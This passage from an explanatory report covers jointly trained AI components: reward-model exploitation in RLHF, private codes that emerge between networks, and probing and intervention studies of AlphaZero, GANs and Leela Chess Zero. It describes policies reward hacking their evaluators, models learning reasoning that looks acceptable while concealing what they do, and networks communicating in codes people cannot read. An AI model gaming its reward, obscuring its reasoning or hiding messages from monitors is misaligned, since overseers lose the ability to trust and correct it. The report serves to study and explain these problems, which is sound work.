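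*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds, again with a larger reward model in place of people. Exploitation decreased as the reward models improved, though for most methods the gains shrank after three rounds. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives. A small amount of exploitation remained after four rounds in every version tested.

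In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) updated the reward model at every training step. The reward model judged whether solutions to mathematics problems matched the known answers. At each step, a rule-based program picked out a correct solution, and a language model rewrote it to reach a wrong answer. The reward model then learned to score the correct version higher. The program was suitable for choosing correct examples because 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted in a test were right. Used alone as the evaluator, it would have rejected many correct solutions, since it recognised only 345 of the 549 in the test.

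The table shows the average scores for one of their starting models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on five mathematics tests.

| Evaluator used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.50 |
| Fixed reward model | 24.80 |
| Rule-based program alone | 42.19 |
| Reward model updated during training | 42.69 |

Updating clearly prevented the collapse. But the result was only half a point better than with the rule-based program alone, so most of the benefit may come from the program's grounded checks, and no such program exists for counselling or fiction.

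The fixed reward model was reasonably accurate by the usual standard, classifying 89.42% of solutions correctly on a separate test. The updated one stayed at around 89.7%. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore weak evidence of how reliable an evaluator will remain when a policy trains against it.

### Why an updated evaluator can still have gaps

Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair their counselling reward model. They collected replies that showed the bad habits they had found, paired each with a good reply to the same prompt, and added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000. A policy trained against the new reward model exploited it too, mostly in different ways. The reward model's accuracy on its own test rose only slightly, from 78.48% to 78.61%.

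New examples correct the evaluator's scores for the flaws they illustrate and perhaps for similar ones, but they can't cover every possible reply. A 100-word reply drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary could take 10⁴⁰⁰ forms, though most would be nonsense, and the retrained model had learned from about 45,000 pairs. Finding an exploit proves that a gap exists, but a search that finds none may just have been too short. In hide-and-seek, box surfing appeared about 270 million games after ramp defence.

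An evaluator that keeps learning can also end up sharing an error with the generator. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that the two may converge on a new form of reward hacking that is harder to notice. Similarly, one of CycleGAN's generators learned to write the hidden pattern and the other learned to read it.

Baldo and colleagues had more success with Dynalize, which leaves the reward model fixed and adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a separate language model checks 32 recent replies and their scores for bad habits that the reward model seems to score highly. It can add one penalty at a time, and another model checks every reply against the current list. Each penalty that applies subtracts 0.5 from the reward. Late in training, the counselling policy scored 3.84 on the separate test, compared with 3.39 without penalties, even though its reward-model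 score was lower.

Many developers monitor a model through its written reasoning. They avoid scoring that reasoning during training, because the model could learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable without revealing what it is doing.

Dynalize can only penalise habits that have already appeared in several replies. The word "Okay" spread just as it had without penalties until the list included one that explicitly covered it.

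## Why builders lose track of what has been learned

Baldo and colleagues could penalise "Okay" because a repeated word is easy to notice. Most of what a network learns is harder to notice. Some of the reasons are specific to training two components together, but most also apply to ordinary neural networks.

### A short program and a large network

The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and AlphaZero's training program is also short, but the network it produces has tens of millions of parameters. If the rules take up 400 bytes and a network has 10 million parameters of 4 bytes each, the network takes up 100,000 times as much space as the rules. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ask where the information in those parameters comes from, since nobody gave AlphaZero any human games.

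AlphaZero's network contains almost no information by one standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given file. In principle, anyone could rerun AlphaZero's training with the same random numbers and get the same parameters, so the network's complexity is hardly greater than that of the training program. A program that plays perfect chess could be even shorter. It could follow every possible continuation to the end of the game and pick the best move, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the board.

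AlphaZero's network replaces that impossible calculation with a large number of learned shortcuts. Finzi and colleagues call the amount of such structure in a dataset its epiplexity. They define it by finding the model that, within a fixed limit on computation, describes the data in the fewest bits, counting both the model and whatever it fails to predict. The size of that model is the epiplexity, and the unpredicted remainder counts as randomness. A rough estimate is the area between a network's training loss curve and its final loss. They use AlphaZero as an illustration and don't estimate its epiplexity. The network's parameter count probably overstates the epiplexity, because many parameters may be redundant.

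Reading the training code therefore shows builders what the network was trained to do, but not which shortcuts it learned. This problem does not require self-play. In one experiment with no opponent and a fixed evaluator, Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours, so eight bits specify the entire rule, one for each possible case. Networks with too little computation to apply the rule step by step seem to have learned larger patterns instead, such as shapes that travel along the row and what happens when they collide. With more computation, networks that wrote out the intermediate steps suddenly did better, and the measured epiplexity dropped, probably because these networks had learned the simple rule.

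Even a builder who reads all the training data may not know what a network will learn from it. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of human chess games, with the final position written either before or after the list of moves. Putting the position first made the games harder to predict, but the networks learned more structure from them. After further training, these networks were also better at judging which side had the advantage.

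Self-play removes one source of explanations. If a network trained on human games favours a strange opening, its builders can look for the games it came from. AlphaZero developed its openings by playing itself, so its builders have no human games to trace them to and no human player to ask about them.

### Strategies without human examples

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers around a track in opposite directions. A player who lands on a lone opposing checker hits it and sends it back to the start. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned the game by playing against itself.

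The network estimates the outcome of any position. To choose a move, TD-Gammon scores every position it could reach and takes the best. After each move, training pulls the earlier estimates toward the newest one:

*w*_(t+1) − *w*_t = *α* × (*Y*_(t+1) − *Y*_t) × Σ_k *λ*^(t−k) ∇*Y*_k.

Here *w*_t is the network's parameters at step *t*, *Y*_t is its estimate, and *α* is the step size. The sum covers every step *k* from the start of the game to step *t*. The gradient ∇*Y*_k shows how each parameter affects the estimate at step *k*, and *λ*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the correction fades for older estimates. Suppose the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and *λ* is 0.7. The difference of 0.1 then corrects the 0.5 estimate with a weight of 1, the one before it with a weight of 0.7, and the one before that with a weight of 0.49. At the end of the game, the real result replaces the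 next estimate.

Tesauro had earlier built Neurogammon, which learned from recorded expert games and used hand-designed features of the board. A self-play network that received only the number of checkers at each location played about as well as Neurogammon after 200,000 games. When Tesauro added Neurogammon's features, the self-play network became much stronger than any earlier backgammon program. TD-Gammon therefore still relied on human ideas about the game, even though it didn't learn from human games. Its 1991 version lost 13 points over 51 games against top players, and a later version lost only one point over 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion.

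TD-Gammon's openings differed from the experts'. For 30 years, nearly all experts had played the 1 in an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by slotting, which means moving a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point. Slotting risks a hit but gives a strong position if the opponent misses. TD-Gammon rated it below splitting, which moves one of the two rearmost checkers from the 24 point to the 23 point.

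TD-Gammon also rated another move above one that Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, had made in the final of the 1988 World Cup. Three world-class commentators had approved of Sylvester's choice. Tesauro compared the two moves with a rollout, in which the program plays each position to the end many times with different dice rolls. TD-Gammon's move scored nearly a tenth of a point more per game.

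A rollout can show that a move works without explaining why. The evidence is also not fully independent, because the same program plays both sides and could mishandle the same kind of position in every game.

Tesauro at first found it hard to see how the program could play so well. Its estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, and a master's choice can depend on much smaller differences. He concluded that the errors mostly cancel when the program compares positions, which made its ranking more reliable than its estimates. Positions one move apart are similar inputs to the network, so its estimates for them are off by about the same amount. If it rates two positions at 0.30 and 0.25 when the true values are 0.20 and 0.15, it still picks the better one.

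He could also interpret a little of the network itself. In the version without hand-designed features, some of the weights formed spatial patterns that resembled features an expert might have designed. That network had only about 8,000 weights, and AlphaZero has more than a thousand times as many.

A program that starts from human games can still develop unfamiliar strategies. The original AlphaGo learned to imitate human players before it trained by self-play. On the famous move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, AlphaGo placed a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would rarely consider playing so early. One commentator at first thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. According to DeepMind, the network that imitated human players had given the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo's search chose it anyway because a different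 network, trained on self-play games, rated the resulting positions highly.

The human games gave DeepMind a way to measure how unusual the move was. AlphaZero's network doesn't provide this measure, because its probabilities predict only what its search would choose. To find out which of AlphaZero's moves would surprise people, its builders would have to train a separate model to imitate human players.

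### Private codes

Two components that train together can develop a way of communicating that people can't read. In *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, Abadi and Andersen (2016) deliberately produced such a code by training three networks, named Alice, Bob and Eve after the usual characters in cryptography. Alice turns a random 16-bit message and a random 16-bit key into 16 numbers. Bob tries to reconstruct the message from the numbers and the key, while Eve tries to do so from the numbers alone.

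Eve's loss is the number of bits it gets wrong. Alice and Bob share the loss

*L* = *B* + (8 − *E*)²/64,

where *B* is Bob's average number of wrong bits and *E* is Eve's. The second term is zero when Eve gets half the bits wrong, which is what guessing would achieve. Pushing Eve's errors higher would be a mistake, because an Eve that got every bit wrong could get them all right by flipping its answers. The formula tolerates small leaks. If Eve gets six bits wrong instead of eight, the penalty is only 4/64, or about 0.06.

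Training alternated between one update for Alice and Bob and two for Eve. In one run, as Bob began to reconstruct the messages, Eve improved too. After about 10,000 steps, a change in the code made Eve's errors rise again, and by 15,000 steps Bob could read almost everything while Eve was close to guessing at random.

Abadi and Andersen then tested the codes more severely. In each of the 14 runs, out of 20, that had reached the initial targets, they froze Alice and Bob and trained five new Eves from scratch. The best new Eve got an average of 6.1 bits wrong. Half of the 20 runs counted as successful, meaning that Bob got at most 0.05 bits wrong and every Eve got at least six wrong. This is weak encryption, since an Eve with six errors still gets two more bits right than it would by guessing.

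The textbook solution to this task is XOR, which flips a message bit wherever the matching key bit is 1. Abadi and Andersen gave the networks a structure that could learn XOR, but the code they examined was not XOR. Many of its outputs were fractions instead of bits. Changing one bit of the key greatly changed three to six of the 16 output numbers, whereas with XOR it would change exactly one. They did not work out fully how the code worked.

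Understanding the task would not be enough to work out the code. Even with XOR, Alice and Bob could match the key bits to the message bits in any order, as long as both used the same order. There are 16!, or about 21 trillion, equally good orders. Training settles on one by chance, so people can identify it only by studying the networks or their messages.

### Facebook's negotiating bots

A private code can also appear by accident. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained bots at Facebook to negotiate over books, hats and balls. Each bot was given its own secret values for the items, and neither earned points without a deal. The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people, then practised negotiating with a partner to win more points. When Lewis and colleagues updated both bots during this practice, the messages drifted away from human language.

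One of these messages contained the phrase "Balls have zero to me to me to me" and went on repeating. The repetition may have meant something to the other bot, such as a quantity, or it may have meant nothing. News stories turned this into a story about researchers panicking and shutting down an AI that had invented its own language. BOOM's *How the story of Facebook shutting its AI after bots invent own language unfolded* traces that story to a Co.Design article about whether researchers should stop AI systems from developing their own languages. Gizmodo describes how later coverage exaggerated it.

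Facebook did stop those conversations, but for a practical reason. The Independent quoted Mike Lewis as saying that "our interest was having bots who could talk to people". In the published method, one bot learns by negotiating with a fixed partner that imitates human negotiators. After every four updates for winning points, the learning bot gets one for imitating people. Some drift remained. The bot's perplexity on human messages, which measures how badly it predicts them, rose from 5.47 before it practised negotiating to 5.86 afterwards.

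In both experiments, the two components gain when one can interpret the other's messages. The same was true of CycleGAN's generators and their hidden pattern. In a purely zero-sum game, neither side benefits from giving the other useful information, so opponents are much less likely to develop a private code.

Every neural network also contains arbitrary codes. Each layer passes numbers to the next, and training the layers together determines what those numbers mean. Tesauro's small backgammon network had 40 units in its middle layer, which could be put in any of 40! (about 8 × 10⁴⁷) orders without changing its play, as long as each unit kept its connections. Training two components together can produce the same kind of code in messages, maps or moves that people expected to be able to read.

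### Training data that nobody reads

Builders could learn something about a system by studying its training data, but a loop produces too much of it to read. In Cowsik and colleagues' system, which starts with two untrained networks, each learner trained on up to 34.36 billion bytes of program output. A person reading 1,500 characters a minute would need almost 44 years of nonstop reading to finish that much text, and most of the output isn't text, which makes it even harder to read.

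Ordinary language models have the same problem on a larger scale, since nobody can read the trillions of words used in pretraining. But that text is usually available before training starts, and whoever holds it can search it afterwards for a name or a phrase. Self-generated data depends on what the generator and evaluator could do at the time, and training may soon stop using older data. By the end of its first run, AlphaGo Zero was no longer training on about 90% of the games it had played.

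Training can leave behaviour whose cause has disappeared. In a game of hide-and-seek, dragging a ramp to the edge of the play area may look pointless to someone who has never seen a seeker climb one. Training may have since replaced the seekers that made the habit useful to the hider. To understand the habit, builders would need the history of the hider's opponents as well as the current network.

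Builders can keep some of that history. Cowsik and colleagues store earlier programs and train on them again, mainly to prevent forgetting. The stored programs could also help people investigate the training, because rerunning a short program with the same random input recreates its output. But those people still have to know what to look for, and anyone who reads a sample, as Bailey and colleagues did with their generated theorems, can easily miss a rare problem.

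### Rewards that leave out clarity

The usual reward does not favor systems that people can understand. AlphaGo Zero earns the same reward for a win whether or not people can follow its moves. Abadi and Andersen's loss counted how many bits were wrong, so a code scored no better for being simple.

The Facebook bots are a good example because their builders wanted them to write clearly, among other things, but the reward did not include clarity. eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry* correctly points out that the researchers gave no points for staying with English. It wrongly says that the bots earned points for efficiency, when the reward was the value of the items each bot won. Lewis and colleagues solved the problem without adding points for English, by using a frozen partner that had learned from human conversations. A bot that wrote gibberish to this partner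 would have had trouble getting a deal.

Although the bots wrote in clear language, their strategies were not obvious. Some expressed interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could later give it up as a concession. Lewis and colleagues had not programmed this tactic, and found it by analysing the conversations. Because the messages were in English, people could recognise the tactic once they looked.

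Training on fixed labels doesn't reward a network for being easy to understand either. A network that names animals in photographs gets the same loss for a correct answer however it computes that answer. But its output is a word people already know. Training on human examples often produces familiar outputs as a side effect, even when the computation behind them is obscure. Training only on a reward lacks this side effect, with or without a second learner.

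### Designs found with a fixed evaluator

Automated searches in engineering are a useful comparison because they often use an evaluator that does not change. In 2024, Karahan and colleagues published a method for designing wireless chips, developed in a project led from Princeton University. These chips contain small metal structures that guide, split and combine radio waves. Engineers usually start with a familiar shape, such as a coil, and adjust its dimensions. Karahan and colleagues instead divided the area into a grid of tiny squares, each either metal or empty. Even a 16 × 16 grid allows 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, patterns.

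Simulating the radio waves in each pattern would take too long, so the group first trained a neural network on simulated examples to predict how a pattern would behave. A search program then varied the squares and kept the patterns whose predicted behaviour came closest to the specification. The network had finished learning before the search began, so only the patterns changed during the search. The group also had circuits manufactured and measured them, so the evidence does not come only from simulation.

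The resulting structures look almost random. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the project, said, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." An engineer can calculate what a whole pattern does but may not be able to explain why a particular patch of metal has to be there. Sengupta also cautioned that human designers have to correct the method's mistakes.

In 2025, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari published designs for gravitational-wave detectors, which use lasers and mirrors to measure tiny distortions of space. Their search began with a large grid of lasers, mirrors and other optical parts with adjustable settings. Making a mirror fully transparent, for example, effectively removed it. A physics simulator calculated how sensitive each arrangement would be, and an optimisation program adjusted the settings to increase sensitivity, starting from many random arrangements. The search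 then removed parts that contributed little.

In simulations, the best designs let astronomers observe a volume of space up to 50 times as large as the best existing plans would, but nobody has built any of the detectors. The physicists published 50 designs for others to study, including some they did not yet understand. Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that early results from such a search looked alien and messy. His group needed months to work out why one design sent the light around an extra ring three kilometres long. The ring reduced quantum noise by a principle that Russian physicists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

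Neither search had two components that both learned, and the detector search did not need a neural network to judge its designs, so automated search alone can produce puzzling results. An optical design is easier to analyze than a large neural network because physicists can remove one mirror at a time, rerun the simulation and compare the result with known physics. Builders can try the same on a network, but it has millions of parameters, and few of them mean anything on their own.

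The table compares the reasons for lost understanding with what happens when only one component learns.

| Reason | Does it come from the loop? | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A short program produces a large network | No | Networks learned complicated patterns from an eight-bit rule with no second learner |
| No human examples keep strategies familiar | Mostly no | The chip and detector searches also found unfamiliar designs, and AlphaGo did so after learning from human games |
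| Components develop their own code | Partly | The layers of any network do this internally, but two components can do it in outputs that people expect to read |
| Nobody reads the training data | Partly | Pretraining data are also too large to read, but they do not change in response to the learner |
| The reward does not pay for clarity | No | The same is true of most training on labels and of the engineering searches |

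In GANs, the loop itself adds another reason, because the discriminator's standard of realism changes during training. Replacing the second learner with a fixed evaluator would make the history of training easier to reconstruct and private codes less likely, but the builders would still have a large network to interpret.

### People catch up

People can learn from a system they cannot fully explain. In 1992, Robertie published an article on TD-Gammon that included the program's rollouts of the disputed openings. A few top players tried splitting and did well in tournaments. By 1995, according to Tesauro, nearly all experts were splitting, and slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play.

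Programs other than TD-Gammon also contributed to the change. Woolsey credited rollouts from three programs with new insights into the openings in *Opening Rolls* (March 1995). The Gammon Press attributes the change to two later programs, Jellyfish and Snowie. Agreement between several programs is better evidence than a rollout by TD-Gammon alone, though programs trained in similar ways may share mistakes.

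Part of the new consensus turned out to be doubtful. The Gammon Press reports that Extreme Gammon, a stronger program, rates slotting as the better play with a roll of 2-1, and that rollouts support this. An earlier version of the article, *Mastering Backgammon*, says that a newer version of Snowie had already switched to slotting in rollouts. So experts who copied the first programs had probably given up a good move.

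Experts also learned where TD-Gammon was weak. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's best players, couldn't read the network, but he analysed dozens of its games. He judged the program better than himself in complex positions and less reliable in simpler ones where a person can calculate the best play, including some endgames.

Go players learned on a much larger scale. In a 2023 study, Shin and colleagues analyzed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the move the program would have chosen. The closer the two estimates were, the better they rated the human move. Decisions improved significantly after programs surpassed people. Professionals also played moves new to the recorded games more often, and these moves were of higher quality than earlier novelties.

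A Go program did the judging, so players who memorised a program's openings would score better even without knowing why the moves worked. The study also can't prove that the programs caused all of the improvement, though the timing makes them the most likely explanation. Professionals can now use such a program to test their own ideas as well as to copy its moves. They play out the reply they expected, see how the program punishes it, and gradually learn what the unfamiliar move was for. This helps them explain the move, but it doesn't show how the network computed it.

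## How researchers make the trained system easier to understand

Go professionals learn from a program's moves without looking inside its network. Anyone who has the parameters can look inside, because a computer can record every number the network calculates in choosing a move. People can learn little from these numbers alone, so researchers relate them to familiar ideas, or change some of them and see what happens to the output. They can also train a system to give answers that are easier to check.

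### How a concept probe works

A concept probe is a simple model trained to estimate a named concept, such as king safety in chess, from a network's internal activity. Researchers calculate the concept's value for each position in a collection. They then run the network on those positions, without changing it, and record its activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. The probe learns a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the concept's value.

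McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained probes on AlphaZero's chess network, which has 20 main layers with 16,384 activations each. If *z*_n is the list of activations in position *n* and *c*_n is the concept's value there, the probe's weights *w* and constant *b* minimise

(1/*N*) Σ_n (*w* · *z*_n + *b* − *c*_n)² + *λ* Σ_i |*w*_i|.

The first term is the average squared error over *N* positions. The second penalizes the size of the weights, which makes the probe use only a few activations. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could learn to calculate king safety by itself, and its success would not show that AlphaZero represents king safety.

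The probe's score on new positions is

*r*² = 1 − Σ(*c*_n − *ĉ*_n)² / Σ(*c*_n − *c̄*)²,

where *ĉ*_n is the probe's prediction and *c̄* is the concept's average value. Suppose the true values in three positions are 1, 2 and 3, and the probe predicts 1, 2 and 2. Its squared errors add up to 1. Always predicting the average, 2, would give a total of 2, so *r*² is 0.5. A perfect probe scores 1.

McGrath and colleagues took most of their concept definitions from Stockfish 8, whose evaluation function already contains formulas for ideas such as king safety and mobility. They added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. The positions came from 100,000 human games.

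They also trained probes directly on the board, on an untrained network, and with random target values. These comparisons matter because the network's input already contains all the information the network can have about a position. For example, the arrangement of the pieces determines how safe the king is. If a probe fails on the board but succeeds on a middle layer of the trained network, the layers before it have put the information into a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

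### The chess concepts in AlphaZero's network

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, but its network contained many human concepts. After 64,000 of a million training steps, a probe could predict Stockfish's overall evaluation with an *r*² above 0.75 from the tenth layer onward. Other probes accurately detected whether a player could capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. Accuracy for the checkmate threat rose throughout the network, which suggests that the network itself computes some of the opponent's possible moves before the search begins.

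To find out when each concept began to matter, McGrath and colleagues reversed the method and used the concepts to predict AlphaZero's estimate of the game's result. The weights in this prediction show which concepts the estimate correlates with at each stage of training. The journal version of their paper (2022) gives the following sequence.

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | The number and value of the pieces (material) and control of space began to help predict AlphaZero's estimate |
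| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility began to help too |
| About 32,000 | Their influence grew quickly, and many probes became much more accurate |
| 25,000–60,000 | Standard opening moves replaced nearly random ones |
| 128,000 | The relative values of the pieces approached those in chess books |

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, compared games between versions of AlphaZero before he saw these results. The version at 32,000 training steps won all 100 games against the version at 16,000. Kramnik thought the earlier version valued pieces only crudely, while the later one valued them well. He thought the main improvement after that was in king safety. His account matches the order in the table and does not depend on probes.

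Some concepts were hard to predict, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, and a few had scores near zero throughout. Many of these concepts involved pawns, and the probe's penalty may partly explain their low scores. A player can have eight pawns spread across the board, so counting them takes more weights than locating a queen. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a concept is missing.

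Even a good probe's mistakes can reveal something about how AlphaZero evaluates positions. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation was most wrong. In 12 of them the probe was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such a capture because Stockfish's search always follows an exchange to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through, so its network has to take the capture into account.

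Human concepts explain the later layers less well. Probes for threats and for some measures of material were most accurate in early layers and then lost accuracy, so the network either discards this information after using it or stores it in a more complicated form. McGrath and colleagues also searched for recurring patterns of activity without starting from human concepts, and most of the patterns they found in the later layers remain unexplained.

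In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar drop in a chess network with 270 million parameters. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. That network learned from positions scored by Stockfish, so representations can move away from human concepts without self-play.

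An explanation of one trained network may not apply to the next. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random parameters and compared the four networks' replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Two networks gave one reply a probability of at least 85%, and the other two gave a different reply a probability of at least 88%. Many experts consider the replies equally good. The concepts that the probes detected developed in much the same way in a second training run, so probe results may carry over better than explanations of why a network prefers a particular move.

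### Why a readable concept may be unused

A probe can find a concept in a network's activations even if the network does not use it. Each of AlphaZero's main layers adds its result to a copy of what it received, so information can pass through many layers without affecting the move. The probe may also have detected something that is only correlated with the concept. If castled kings are usually safe in the test games, a probe could predict king safety fairly well from an activation that only records castling.

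Researchers could try to settle the question by changing the concept on the board and watching the output, but changing one chess concept can change others. Suppose a queen is shielding its king from an enemy rook that could capture the queen. Moving the queen to safety would put the king in check, so any change in AlphaZero's output could be due to the check rather than to the queen's safety.

A probe shows where information is available in the network, but not what later layers do with it. It also doesn't explain a particular move or predict where the program will fail.

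### Extracting concepts that people may not have

Concept probes can only find ideas that someone has already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; earlier version released as a preprint in 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't.

They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. The knowledge that separates two such strong versions is likely to be advanced. In each position, AlphaZero's search produced a best continuation and several worse ones. Schut and colleagues then looked for a direction in the network's activity that separated the best continuation from the others:

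minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*_t⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*_t⁻ at every step *t*.

Here *v* gives each activation a weight, and ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The activations are *z*_t⁺ along the best continuation and *z*_t⁻ along a worse one. If the plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the formula as written, so a useful solution also needs some minimum difference between the two sides.

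Suppose there are only two activations, with values of 3 and 1 on the best continuation and 1 and 2 on a worse one. If the weighted sum has to be at least 1 higher for the best continuation, the smallest weights that work are 0.5 for the first activation and 0 for the second. In the real calculation, one set of weights has to satisfy many such conditions at once, which makes an accidental solution less likely.

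The result is an unnamed candidate concept, represented by a list of numbers. Schut and colleagues illustrated each concept with other positions in which the same numbers separated AlphaZero's plan from worse plans. They then applied two filters.

The teachability filter tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn a concept from examples. This "student" initially chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. Schut and colleagues trained it on some of these positions, with the final version's move probabilities as the target, and tested it on the rest. Students trained on a concept's positions improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training. The filter removed 97.6%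 of the candidate concepts.

For the novelty filter, Schut and colleagues ran positions from human games and from AlphaZero's games through the network and found the main directions in which the activations varied for each set. They kept a concept only if a combination of directions from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than the same number of directions from human games, however many directions they used. The filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that remained after the earlier filter, so about 17 out of every 1,000 initial candidates would have passed both.

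Here, "novel" means only that an idea is missing from the human games, which the filter represents using AlphaZero's network. A grandmaster may know such an idea and have good reasons not to play it.

One surviving concept combines familiar ideas into an unfamiliar plan. In one of its positions, the natural move places White's bishop on a good central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal. Black would push a pawn to drive it away, and the bishop would then retreat to the central square. The detour helps White several moves later, when White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. By the usual count, White has traded 9 points for 6, but the pawn move has left Black's king exposed, and White is better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

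This explains AlphaZero's choice but does not identify the concept. In another position that illustrates the same concept, White prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that what the positions have in common may not be clear. When they tried to relate the concept to known ones, they linked it to gaining space and recapturing pieces, which is too general to guide a player.

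### Testing four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then taught the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first tried to find AlphaZero's move in a set of puzzles, usually four for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. Finally, they solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

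| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). By these counts, the fourth grandmaster improved by about 9 percentage points, but the journal article gives 6, which would match a score of 7 out of 16.

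Of the 13 concepts tested, scores rose for eight, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. Scores for two concepts fell by at least one puzzle each and the total gain was 11, so the standard error across concepts has to be at least 0.32. The average gain would still be more than twice that, so chance alone is not a very likely explanation, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error would imply.

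A bigger problem is that the study had no control group of grandmasters. The student networks had one, in effect, because some of them trained on random positions. No grandmasters studied random AlphaZero positions or solved a second set of puzzles without instruction. The four may have learned the particular concepts, or only that the answer in this test was usually a strange, slow move. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility and argue that elite players look for such moves anyway. But the first grandmaster scored zero before study, and could have improved a lot just by learning to expect such moves.

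Chance differences in difficulty between the two sets of puzzles could also have affected the result. Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles at random, but each test had only four per concept, so one hard puzzle can change the outcome. They call the study a proof of concept and say a larger one is needed.

AlphaZero's move also counts as the right answer in the puzzles, so a higher score shows that the grandmasters agreed with AlphaZero more often, not that they would win more games. Their comments suggest that they understood many of the plans, which one grandmaster described as "not natural". The method helps people explain AlphaZero's choices but leaves the computation largely unexplained. Nobody tested whether the grandmasters could predict AlphaZero's mistakes.

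### Switching off parts of a GAN

A stronger test of whether a network uses something is to remove it and see what changes. Bau, Zhu and colleagues did this with image generators in *GAN Dissection* (2018). Each unit in a middle layer of the generator produces a coarse map of where in the picture it is active. The researchers compared these maps with the output of a separate program that labels the objects in an image.

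The score is the area where the unit is active and the object is present, divided by the total area where either is true. If a unit is active over 80 pixels, trees cover 100 pixels, and 60 pixels belong to both, the score is 60/(80 + 100 − 60) = 0.5. A unit with a high score may be a "tree unit", but so far this is only a correlation, as with a probe.

Bau and colleagues then set a group of tree units to zero and let the generator finish the picture. In pictures of churches, the trees disappeared and the generator filled the gap with plausible background. The researchers could also add objects by raising a unit's activity at a chosen place. Raising the activity of door units produced a door on a building's wall but usually had no effect in the sky, so later layers must take the surroundings into account.

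Tables and chairs were harder to remove from pictures of conference rooms. Switching off their units made the furniture smaller or sparser but didn't eliminate it, probably because the generator represents objects typical of these rooms in many units at once.

Nobody had labelled trees or doors for the GAN, and its discriminator only judged whether whole pictures looked real. The experiments therefore explain part of a computation that the builders had not designed. Bau and colleagues also identified units that produced visible flaws, and made the pictures more realistic by switching those units off. Builders can learn something about the generator's limits this way, but only about flaws they have already noticed.

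### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Interventions can also test whether a network uses a particular process, such as looking ahead. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, normally searches as AlphaZero does, but its policy network can choose a good move without search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether the network does this only by recognising patterns in the current position or also by calculating later moves.

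They chose puzzles with a single best line of play that were hard to solve without considering future moves. Their main method was activation patching, which works as follows:

1. Run the network on a puzzle and record its probability for the correct move.
2. Make a small change to the board so that the move no longer works, and record the network's activations.
3. Run the original puzzle again, but replace the activations for one square with those from the changed board.
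4. Measure how much the probability of the correct move falls.

The researchers measured how much the log-odds of the move fell. The odds are the probability that the network picks the move divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If the probability drops from 0.8 to 0.5, the odds drop from 4 to 1, and the log-odds fall by log 4, or about 1.39.

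Patching most squares had little effect. Patching the squares where later moves in the winning line would land had an unusually large effect, even though the network was only choosing the first move. A pattern that depended only on the current position would give these squares no special importance.

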